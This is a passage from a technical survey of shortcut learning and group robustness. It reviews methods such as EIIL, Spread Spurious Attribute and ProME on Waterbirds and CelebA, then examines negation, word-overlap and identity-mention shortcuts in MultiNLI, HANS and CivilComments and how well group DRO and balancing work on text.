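Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, sort the training data into environments, which are parts of the data in which the spurious correlation has different strengths. Their method, EIIL, starts from a reference model $\Phi$, usually a network trained with ERM. If $\Phi$ used only core features, pictures with the same output should have the same mix of labels in every environment:

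$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2]$$

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that predict the label equally well in every environment. EIIL searches for the two environments that violate this condition most strongly. It gives each picture a probability of belonging to each environment and adjusts these probabilities by gradient ascent. A new network then trains on the two environments with either group DRO or invariant risk minimisation.

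In Waterbirds, 1,241 training pictures have water in the background, and a reference model that uses only the background can't tell them apart. EIIL can violate the condition completely by putting the 1,057 waterbirds among them in one environment and the 184 landbirds in the other. If it also puts the landbirds on land with the waterbirds on water, one environment contains all 4,555 majority pictures and the other contains all 240 minority pictures.

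But other splits violate the condition just as strongly. Creager and colleagues' analysis implies that putting every waterbird in one environment and every landbird in the other is one such split, and group DRO would then balance only the classes. In practice, most of the minority pictures ended up in the same environment. Group DRO on the inferred environments reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. Reference models that hadn't finished training worked better, probably because networks pick up the background early.

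The method assumes that the reference model relies mainly on the shortcut. Creager and colleagues tested this with another set of coloured digits, in which colour predicted the label 85% of the time in training but was usually wrong in the test. They flipped a share of the labels at random, which made shape less reliable. With 25% flipped, colour was a better predictor than shape in training, and ERM learned colour, scoring 13.8% in the test. EIIL scored 68.4%, slightly more than the 65.5% that invariant risk minimisation achieved using the environments that came with the dataset.

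When fewer than 10% of the labels were flipped, ERM learned the shape and did well, but EIIL failed because it split the data by how well shape predicted the label, which made shape look like the unreliable feature. EIIL did well at every noise level when Creager and colleagues gave it a reference model that used only colour. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't easily tell which situation applies, and with few flipped labels EIIL can produce a worse classifier than ERM.

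### Spreading a few group labels

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, don't need the first network to fail. They use the group labels of the validation set to train a network that predicts the spurious attribute, such as the background. This network guesses the attribute of every training picture, and group DRO then treats the guesses as true. (A pretrained vision-language model can also supply such guesses.)

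The attribute predictor also learns from unlabelled pictures, by treating its own confident predictions as correct. In CelebA this could leave the rare group with too small a share of the training pictures, because the predictor becomes confident about common groups first. Nam and colleagues therefore set a separate confidence threshold for each group, so that every group contributes about the same number of pictures. With 5% of the validation set, they had only eight labelled pictures of blond men. The hair colour of every training picture was known, so the predictor had to predict only the gender. A fixed threshold selected more than 105,000 pictures for training, but only 0.7% were pictures labelled blond and predicted to show men. Separate thresholds selected about 2,400 pictures and raised that share to 29.5%. The predictor then recognised the gender of 75.7% of the blond men, up from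 67.8%.

The method assumes that the developer knows the spurious attribute, that a network can recognise it, and that the labelled sample includes every group. It makes no assumption about which feature is easier or which a network learns first. On the full validation set, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA. Group DRO with all the training labels reached 89.2% and 88.5% in the same study.

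The next table shows what happens with fewer labelled validation pictures.

| Share of validation set | Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Spread Spurious Attribute, Waterbirds | Just Train Twice, CelebA | Spread Spurious Attribute, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.7% | 89.0% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| 10% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 87.1% | 82.2% | 86.7% |

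Five percent of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 pictures, including roughly seven waterbirds on land. Each of those seven changes the group's measured accuracy by about 15 points, so choosing hyperparameters is largely a matter of luck. It seems better to use the same labels for training as well.

Lokhande and colleagues object to guessing group labels when the groups are sensitive, because a guess may be wrong or may reveal a gender or race that someone chose not to disclose. They instead consider every assignment of the unlabelled examples to groups that roughly matches the known group proportions, and train against the one with the highest loss. If the true assignment is one of those considered, this loss can't be lower than the true group DRO loss. The method therefore limits the worst-group loss without inferring anyone's group.

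### What if the validation set has no group labels either?

Idrissi and colleagues repeated their model selection without group labels, choosing the hyperparameters and the epoch with the highest average validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

| Method | Group labels in training | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy | Drop |
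|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

ERM with group labels only in the validation set (73.5%) did better than every method with group labels only in the training set (68.4% at best). On these benchmarks, group labels help more in choosing a model than in training one. Validation sets are smaller, so they take less work to label, but the result weakens the claim that methods like Just Train Twice need no group labels. Without any group labels, Just Train Twice did worse than ERM.

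Liu and colleagues had found the same in their own experiments. When tuned for average accuracy, Just Train Twice fell to a worst-group accuracy of 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, and Learning from Failure fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM networks with standard settings had reached 60.0% and 41.1%, so Just Train Twice lost almost all its advantage over ERM.

Tuning for average performance favours networks that use the shortcut, as it does in Bombari and Mondelli's model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, such tuning typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training, which undo the method's effect. Selecting networks by their accuracy on the worst class is one alternative that needs no group labels. A validation set with balanced groups would also help, but balancing the groups requires knowing them.

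To collect even a few hundred group labels, a developer has to know what the spurious attribute is. A developer who knows that backgrounds are the problem can label the backgrounds of a validation set in an afternoon, but one who has never noticed the metal token in the X-ray scans wouldn't know to label it.

### ProME (2026)

Recent work makes fuller use of the labelled validation set. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, first train a network briefly with ERM and compute a prototype for each class, which is the average direction of its feature vectors. Each training picture then gets a margin

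$$s(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{y'})$$

where $\phi(x)$ is its feature vector, $\mu_y$ the prototype of its own class and $\mu_{y'}$ that of the other class. A waterbird on land should have a low margin, because its background makes it resemble the landbirds. The method splits the training set at the median margin and continues training with penalties that discourage differences between the two halves.

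A split at the median margin can't isolate the exceptions in Waterbirds. Even if all 240 had the lowest margins, they would make up only 10% of the lower half, and the background would still predict the correct label for the other 90%. Wang and colleagues report that 68% of the low-margin pictures conflict with the shortcut, but this figure must refer to test pictures, where conflicts are much more common.

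ProME then saves the network at several points in training. For each saved version, it fits a new last layer on the validation set, with equal weight for every group, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Selecting after refitting makes sense because a network with good features can still score poorly with its old last layer.

Wang and colleagues list results by how much each method uses group labels. All the figures except ProME's come from earlier papers.

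| Use of group labels | Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| None | XRM with group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Validation set, to select | EIIL | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Validation set, to select | Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Validation set, to select | Automatic feature reweighting | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| Validation set, to fit and select | Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.0% | 89.8% |
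| Validation set, to fit and select | Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Validation set, to fit and select | ProME | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Training set, and validation set to select | Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% |

ProME outperforms deep feature reweighting by only 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.0 point on CelebA. Its clearest gain is on a text dataset.

Refitting the last layer seems to account for most of ProME's success on Waterbirds. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the first stage, including one that split the data by loss instead of margin and one without the penalties. Their worst-group accuracies ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. The version with ProME's own margin and penalties scored lowest after refitting, though the differences are within the variation between runs. Accuracy was 92.5% when they fitted the last layer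 on validation pictures, but 73.8% when they used group-balanced training pictures. The validation set has 133 labelled waterbirds on land, so how well the method infers the groups in the training set hardly matters.

XRM is the exception in the table. It infers groups without any group labels, even for validation, yet comes within about 3 points of group DRO on Waterbirds and matches it on CelebA. This would be a much stronger result than the others if it held up under the kind of replication in which Just Train Twice lost its advantage.

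## Do text classifiers learn the same kind of shortcut?

Text classifiers also learn shortcuts, which can leave them accurate on average but inaccurate on small groups. Unlike the Waterbirds background, most of the known shortcuts apply to only some of the texts, and many involve words that help determine the correct label.

### Negation words and contradiction

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, where a classifier is given a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (meaning the hypothesis must be true if the premise is), contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch".

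This example comes from the instructions for SNLI, a large dataset written by crowdworkers. Each worker saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. A later dataset, MultiNLI (MNLI), used the same procedure with texts from several genres. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers' habits had left clues to the label. Negating a sentence is an easy way to contradict it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. In SNLI, "cat" also became a strong sign of contradiction, probably because many captions describe dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment, perhaps because workers copied the example in the instructions.

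To measure these clues, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, compared with 34 to 35% for always choosing the most common label. Since the task is to judge the relation between two sentences, the extra accuracy must come from how people wrote the hypotheses. Like Xiao and colleagues' test on backgrounds without objects, this shows what a classifier can learn from the clues, but not how much an ordinary classifier uses them.

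Gururangan and colleagues therefore tested ordinary models separately on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. On MultiNLI's first test set, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap suggests that the models used the clues, but some examples with clues may also be easier for legitimate reasons, such as "animal" being a more general word than "dog".

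Expert annotation doesn't remove the problem. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) found similar clues in a dataset that physicians annotated, with premises from clinical notes. The dataset's contradictions often negate the premise or say that the patient is in good health.

### The groups of MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues divided MultiNLI into six groups, by label and by whether the example contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Idrissi and colleagues, who look for these words in the hypothesis, give the training counts:

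| Label | Without a negation word | With a negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 (30.0%) | 11,158 (76.1%) |
| Entailment | 67,376 (35.2%) | 1,521 (10.4%) |
| Neutral | 66,630 (34.8%) | 1,992 (13.6%) |
| Total | 191,504 | 14,671 |

A negation word is nearly as good a sign of contradiction as a water background is of a waterbird (76% against 85%). But every Waterbirds picture has a background, while only 7.1% of the 206,175 MultiNLI examples contain one of the four negation words. In the rest, the three labels are almost equally common, so the absence of a negation word barely helps predict the label. The best rule based on these words alone answers "contradiction" when one is present and "entailment" otherwise, and it is right for 38.1% of the training examples. Always answering "entailment" is right for 33.4%, and the background-only rule on Waterbirds is right for 95%.

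A classifier therefore can't do well on MultiNLI without learning much more than this shortcut. The training set also has far more exceptions than the one for Waterbirds, with 1,521 examples in the smallest group instead of 56. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to fine-tune BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Its average test accuracy was 82.5% and its worst-group accuracy was 65.7%. This gap of about 17 points is less than half the gap on Waterbirds.

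The shortcut can still cause many errors within small groups while hardly affecting average accuracy. Examples that have a negation word but aren't contradictions make up 1.7% of the training set. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), the worst group for standard models tends to be neutral examples with negation. Sagawa and colleagues had instead given contradictions without negation as their example of a group at risk, but that group contains more than a quarter of the data, and the lack of a negation word is only weak evidence against contradiction.

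### Word overlap and HANS

A classifier can also take shortcuts that depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

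They tested three versions of this rule with the HANS dataset. For each version, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a model can't reject a hypothesis as implausible. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows how many MultiNLI training pairs support or contradict each version, and how BERT did on HANS after training on MultiNLI.

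| Rule: the premise entails | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | BERT, rule is right | BERT, rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis made of its words | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of its words | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete grammatical unit in it | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. Three older models scored between 1% and 11% on the HANS examples where the rules give the wrong answer. When the two sentences differed only in having their subject and object swapped, BERT was wrong every time. Crowdworkers also found HANS fairly hard, but they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

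BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, since earlier work had shown that it can match verbs to their subjects, but MultiNLI did little to train it to use that information. Only about 0.6% of the 392,702 pairs in the full training set have a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise, and 89% of those are entailments. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify these correctly with another shortcut, predicting "contradiction" whenever that pattern appears.

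When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%. BERT might have just learned the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some sentence types left out of training. BERT did well on some of the missing types and failed on others. In one run, every added pair with a passive premise was a non-entailment, and BERT then misclassified every test pair whose passive premise entailed the hypothesis. BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from the added data, as the skin-lesion classifier may have from the pasted patches.

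HANS may exaggerate how much models rely on overlap. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compared it with ordinary MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. On the non-entailments, BERT scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on the MultiNLI pairs. RoBERTa-large, a larger and more thoroughly pretrained model, scored 56.2% and 93.6%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar. The MultiNLI pairs probably understate the reliance on overlap, because a negation in the premise reveals many of the answers.

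### Identity groups and toxic comments

CivilComments is a dataset of comments from online forums that a classifier must label as toxic or not. Annotators also recorded whether each comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim, or another religion. In the version that Idrissi and colleagues use, about 40% of the comments mention at least one. Of these, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest.

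This correlation is weak, but it covers many more texts than the negation words do. Its structure is most like CelebA's. Always answering "not toxic" is correct for 88.7% of the comments, and no rule based only on identity mentions does better. A mention can still shift an uncertain prediction towards "toxic", so a forum that relied on such a classifier might delete harmless comments about Muslims or gay people.

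Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained BERT on CivilComments with ERM and measured an average accuracy of 92.6%, but only 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups. Each group contains either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention a given identity. This gap alone doesn't prove that the model uses identity mentions, because toxic comments are rare and a classifier may miss many of them whether or not they mention an identity.

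### Which shortcuts do models actually use?

Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to separate correlations in a dataset from those that a model uses. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are correlated with a label both in one part of the data and in a second, held-out part.
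3. GPT-4o edits texts to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the label.
4. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls clearly and consistently after the edits, the pattern counts as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

On MultiNLI, the search narrowed 625 candidates to ten. Ravuru and Srivastava then tested each on three training runs of BERT and three of RoBERTa. The "share" column shows how often the pattern occurs among examples with the associated label.

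| Pattern | Label | Share | Change in probability (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 88.5% | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 38.7% | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 26.2% | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 31.6% | −7.9 | Both |
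| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 6.4% | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 9.1% | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.0% | −6.7 | BERT |
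| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, but negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 1.0% | −7.4 | Neither |

The changes in probability are evidently BERT's, because RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT used. RoBERTa still relied on negation in the hypothesis and seems to have avoided only some of the rarer combinations.

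The pattern with the largest effect, more than two shared words, is very loose. A pair can qualify by sharing only "the", "a" and "is", and the published figures imply that about three quarters of all pairs qualify. Of those pairs, 39% are entailments, compared with a third of the whole sample. A fall of 15 points is large for such weak evidence, but it is an upper limit on this pattern's effect because an edit often removes several patterns at once, and replacing a repeated word with a synonym can make the inference harder. The edits also sometimes change the correct label, although 94 of 100 accepted edits kept it in one check.

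Of the ten patterns in the table, the last has the strongest correlation with its label. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that a strong correlation in the data needn't affect the model, but this example isn't convincing. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, about as much as removing some patterns that passed. Since it occurs in only 1% of contradictions, the test may have had too few examples to detect the effect reliably.

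The four words that define MultiNLI's groups occur in 16.3% of contradictions, while the negation pattern, which includes "not" and contractions such as "didn't", occurs in 31.6%. The broader pattern is more weakly correlated with contradiction, because 53% of the pairs that match it are contradictions, compared with 76% of the pairs that contain one of the four words. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI therefore covers only a small and unusually strong part of the negation shortcut.

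On CivilComments, both models used all ten patterns that the search found. Removing names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 52 points in one run, and removing religious words lowered it by 43. These figures are hard to interpret because the edits usually removed all the patterns in a comment together, including any insults. With only one pattern removed at a time, BERT still used nine of the ten.

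Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, 67 points. As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on two sets of film reviews, where the patterns were words like "bad" and "worst". None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect, which they had expected because such words express the label itself. But insults are also part of what makes a comment toxic, so by that reasoning removing them shouldn't have had much effect either. Perhaps it is easier to rewrite a bad review without the word "bad" than to keep a comment equally toxic without its insults. If so, some of the edits changed the label, and the effects measured on CivilComments are too high.

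### Larger language models and broader concepts

BERT and RoBERTa are small and old by current standards. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) trained larger language models as classifiers and tested them on HANS, where always answering "entailment" scores 50%. With ordinary training, BERT-large scored 73.8% and T5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, scored 78.9%. GPT-2 medium and large scored 61.2% and 70.8%. They also tested models trained to recognise duplicate questions on PAWS, a two-label set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. BERT-large scored 42.9% on PAWS, and T5-3B scored only 51.2%. Larger models did better within each family but still made these errors.

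The results don't carry over directly to the language models of 2026, which are far more capable and often classify text from a written instruction. Like zero-shot CLIP, such a model may have learned similar correlations from data outside the task's dataset. A prompt can also introduce new ones. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5's answers were more skewed when the few labelled example reviews in its prompt linked a topic with one label.

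Zhou and colleagues were interested in shortcuts that depend on a concept rather than on particular words. If most reviews that mention food are positive, a model may come to favour "positive" for a review of a "Thai steak", even if those words never appeared in training. They measured this by comparing accuracy on texts with and without a concept $c$. Let $\Delta_1$ be the difference for positive texts and $\Delta_0$ the difference for negative ones. With two labels, the bias is

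$$\text{Bias@C} = \Delta_1 - \Delta_0$$

Suppose a model is right for 90% of reviews that don't mention music, 95% of positive reviews that do, and 83% of negative reviews that do. The last two figures differ from the first by 5 and −7 points, so the bias is $5 - (-7) = 12$ points. Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on the IMDB film reviews and measured a bias of almost exactly 12 points for music. The bias for comedy was 2.5 points.

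A positive value can have causes other than a shortcut. For example, people who mention the music in a film they liked may also write clearer reviews. Zhou and colleagues therefore strengthened the correlations by keeping only positive or only negative reviews among the training reviews that mention a concept. For colour in shoe reviews, the bias rose from 1.4 to 15.0 points, and accuracy on reviews that mention colour fell from 55.5% to 48.2% (with five possible ratings). This is fairly strong evidence that the model learned the link between colour and good ratings. For music, however, the bias fell from 12.1 to 8.3 points, so much of the original value may have had another cause.

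Concepts in text resemble image backgrounds more closely than single words do. Forests vary in appearance, but a network can represent them similarly and link them all to landbirds. Zhou and colleagues found that DistilBERT also gave similar representations to words for the same concept, such as "small" and "sizing".

### Can a word be cut away like a background?

A waterbird is still a waterbird on any background, but removing "not" from a sentence often changes the correct label. Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to describe this difference. Let $x_i$ be a feature of a text with label $y$, and let $Y(\cdot)$ be the label the text would have if someone changed that feature. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, averaged over the rest of the text, are

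$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\, Y = y\big)$$

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\, Y \neq y\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that removing a feature changes the label, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding it produces the label. Both are close to zero for a director's name in a film review and for the background in Waterbirds. A negation word has a high PN but a low PS, because many sentences with "not" aren't contradictions. Word overlap is similar, since replacing a shared word at random usually turns an entailment into something else. Joshi and colleagues call all of these features spurious because none is sufficient for the label, but argue that a good classifier should ignore only those that are also unnecessary.

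Their experiments show why this matters for balancing. They added "!!" to some MultiNLI hypotheses as an artificial irrelevant feature, then trained RoBERTa-large only on examples with the feature, or only on examples without it, and tested it on the other kind. Each training set had equally many examples of each label. For "!!" this made little difference. But a model trained on pairs with high word overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially on entailments, even though overlap was not correlated with the label in its training data. The two kinds of pair require different knowledge. A model may need to know that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same for a high-overlap pair, and that northern Canada is cold for a low-overlap pair.

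Joshi and colleagues also tried to delete each feature from the model's internal representation. Deleting the information about "!!" hardly affected accuracy, while deleting the information about overlap lowered accuracy considerably on pairs that overlapped but weren't entailments. A classifier needs to represent "not" to understand "not bad", so removing that information altogether is the wrong goal.

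A low worst-group accuracy therefore means something slightly different on MultiNLI than on Waterbirds. It may show that the model uses "never" as a cue for "contradiction", or that it hasn't learned the harder ways "never" combines with other words. The UNMASK edits partly solve this problem. They remove the negation word but are meant to keep the meaning, for instance by changing "did not stay" to "left". If the model's answer changes, it was relying on the word itself.

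Identity mentions fall between these cases. Replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" in a comment shouldn't usually change whether it is toxic, but some comments are toxic only because they attack a group.

### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a much broader view. In a language-understanding task, they argue, no single word should give any information about the label, because its effect depends on the context. "Amazing" may appear after "not", or in a sarcastic remark. With two labels, this requires

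$$P(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every word } x_i$$

In one model of how text datasets become biased, any correlation between a single word and the label counts as spurious. In this model, people writing examples start from balanced data but reject some combinations of word and label. If they discard a share $r$ of the negative reviews containing "amazing" and draw new examples instead, positive reviews make up $1/(2-r)$ of the reviews containing the word, or 56% when $r = 0.2$. Collecting more data in the same way makes this bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

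Gardner and colleagues used this idea to test every word in SNLI. With three labels the expected share is a third, and for a word that occurs $n$ times with an observed share $\hat p$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat p - 1/3}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}/n}}$$

A share of 36% gives $z = 0.6$ for a word that occurs 100 times and 5.7 for one that occurs 10,000 times. The threshold is about 5 after correction for the 28,000 words tested. Very common words like "to" and "for" therefore pass it as signs of neutral hypotheses, although their correlations are slight. To see whether models use such words, Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single-word inputs. On average, words with high scores raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 points more than words with low scores. But single-word inputs are so unlike normal examples that this result is weak evidence of how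 the model treats whole sentences.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that almost every word in a natural dataset would fail this definition, even without annotator bias. In his example, reviewers call a dish "delicious" or "disappointing", with or without a negation. For neither the adjective nor the negation to be correlated with the sentiment on its own, half of the positive reviews would have to say something like "isn't disappointing" and half of the negative ones something like "wasn't delicious". Even then, changing either word would reverse the sentiment, so a word can matter to the label without being correlated with it.

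A word can also correlate with sentiment without affecting it. If most reviewers like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" both become signs of a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" usually changes it. Eisenstein would concentrate on correlations like the one with "pizza". Finding them takes knowledge of the task, because word counts alone can't distinguish them from correlations like the one with "amazing". Whether a replacement leaves the label unchanged seems a more useful criterion for choosing groups, because it covers the background in Waterbirds and the director's name, but not "amazing".

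Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps to classify real reviews, but their definition is meant to exclude such cues from tests of whether a machine understands language. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) uses four training examples to show that balancing single words doesn't guarantee such a test. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good". If the pairs were balanced as well, the model would have nothing to learn from in these examples.

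Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that a model should keep some of these correlations. Most texts leave much of their context unstated, so a reader needs default assumptions, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. The assumption is sometimes wrong, but it is the best guess without further information.

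## Do group-robust methods work on text?

Group-robust methods also work on text, where the best ones raise worst-group accuracy by about 10 points. They rank differently than on images. On MultiNLI, group DRO helps a lot and balancing the groups does little, but on CivilComments balancing does at least as well as group DRO.

### Results on MultiNLI and CivilComments

The table gives worst-group test accuracy for BERT.

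| Source | Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | ERM | 66.4% | – |
| | Group reweighting | 64.8% | – |
| | Group DRO | 77.7% | – |
| Idrissi and colleagues | ERM | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| | Just Train Twice | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| | Class reweighting | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| | Class subsampling | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| | Group reweighting | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| | Group subsampling | 68.9% | 71.8% |
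| | Group DRO | 78.0% | 69.9% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | ERM | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| | Deep feature reweighting | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| | Spread Spurious Attribute | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | ERM | – | 59.0% |
| | Deep feature reweighting | – | 71.8% |

The ERM results on MultiNLI agree closely, unlike those on Waterbirds, so a badly tuned baseline doesn't explain group DRO's advantage on MultiNLI. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned the methods equally, group DRO beat ERM by 10.4 points, more than any method did on either image dataset. Lucky settings can't explain the advantage either, since their fifth-best configuration of group DRO still reached 76.4%.

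Group DRO needs early stopping on MultiNLI. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT until it fit nearly every training example, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of only 66.4%, less than one percentage point above ERM. A stronger penalty on large parameters, which had worked well on the image datasets, didn't help BERT.

The ranking of the methods is less certain on CivilComments, where Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three that train with group labels. Much of the gain on this dataset also comes from balancing the classes, since only 11% of the comments are toxic. Class reweighting alone adds 6 points, but it adds almost nothing on MultiNLI, where the three labels are equally common.

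Class subsampling did 10 points worse than ERM on CivilComments. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that subsampling may discard all examples of the worst group, but this is unlikely because, based on their counts, the method keeps every toxic comment and about 11,600 of the non-toxic comments that mention an identity. In the full training set, most comments are non-toxic with or without an identity mention. After class subsampling, 61% of comments with a mention are toxic, against 40% of the rest, so the best guess for a comment with a mention changes from non-toxic to toxic. Class reweighting produces the same proportions, and its best configuration did much better than class subsampling, but its fifth-best reached only 52.6%.

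CivilComments results from different papers are hard to compare because the groups differ. To train group DRO, Idrissi and colleagues merge the eight identities into one attribute, giving four groups. Kirichenko and colleagues report results for the worst of the 16 overlapping groups that Ravuru and Srivastava also use. Merging can hide an identity on which the classifier does badly, while the 16 groups leave out comments that mention no identity. Hill and colleagues note that both versions are in use. MultiNLI groups also vary between papers. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of prompt optimisation, groups the examples by genre instead of negation, so its worst-group accuracy is weak evidence about the negation shortcut.

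### Why does balancing fail on MultiNLI?

Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that this happens because the shortcut covers so little of MultiNLI. Only 7.1% of the examples contain one of the four negation words. Balancing removes the correlation completely, but group subsampling discards most of the data to do so, keeping 1,521 examples per group, or 9,126 out of 206,175. They argue that reweighting with early stopping has a similar effect. Group DRO can correct a mild correlation more gently.

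The share of data discarded can't fully explain why group subsampling works less well on MultiNLI. It keeps 4.4% of MultiNLI, but it works well on Waterbirds and CelebA, where it keeps only 4.7% and 3.4%. Pretraining may explain the difference. A network pretrained on ImageNet already has good features for birds, whereas BERT probably has to learn much of natural language inference from MultiNLI itself. On CivilComments, group subsampling with four groups keeps 19% of the data, so it hurts performance less.

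For reweighting, missing data is an even weaker explanation. The best reweighted model on MultiNLI trained for two epochs, by which time it would have seen about 64% of the entailments without negation and each entailment with negation about 45 times. Equal group weights give half the total weight to the 7.1% of examples with a negation word. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that reweighting overemphasises the rare group in this way at the expense of the others. Group DRO can shift weight away from a rare group once its loss has fallen.

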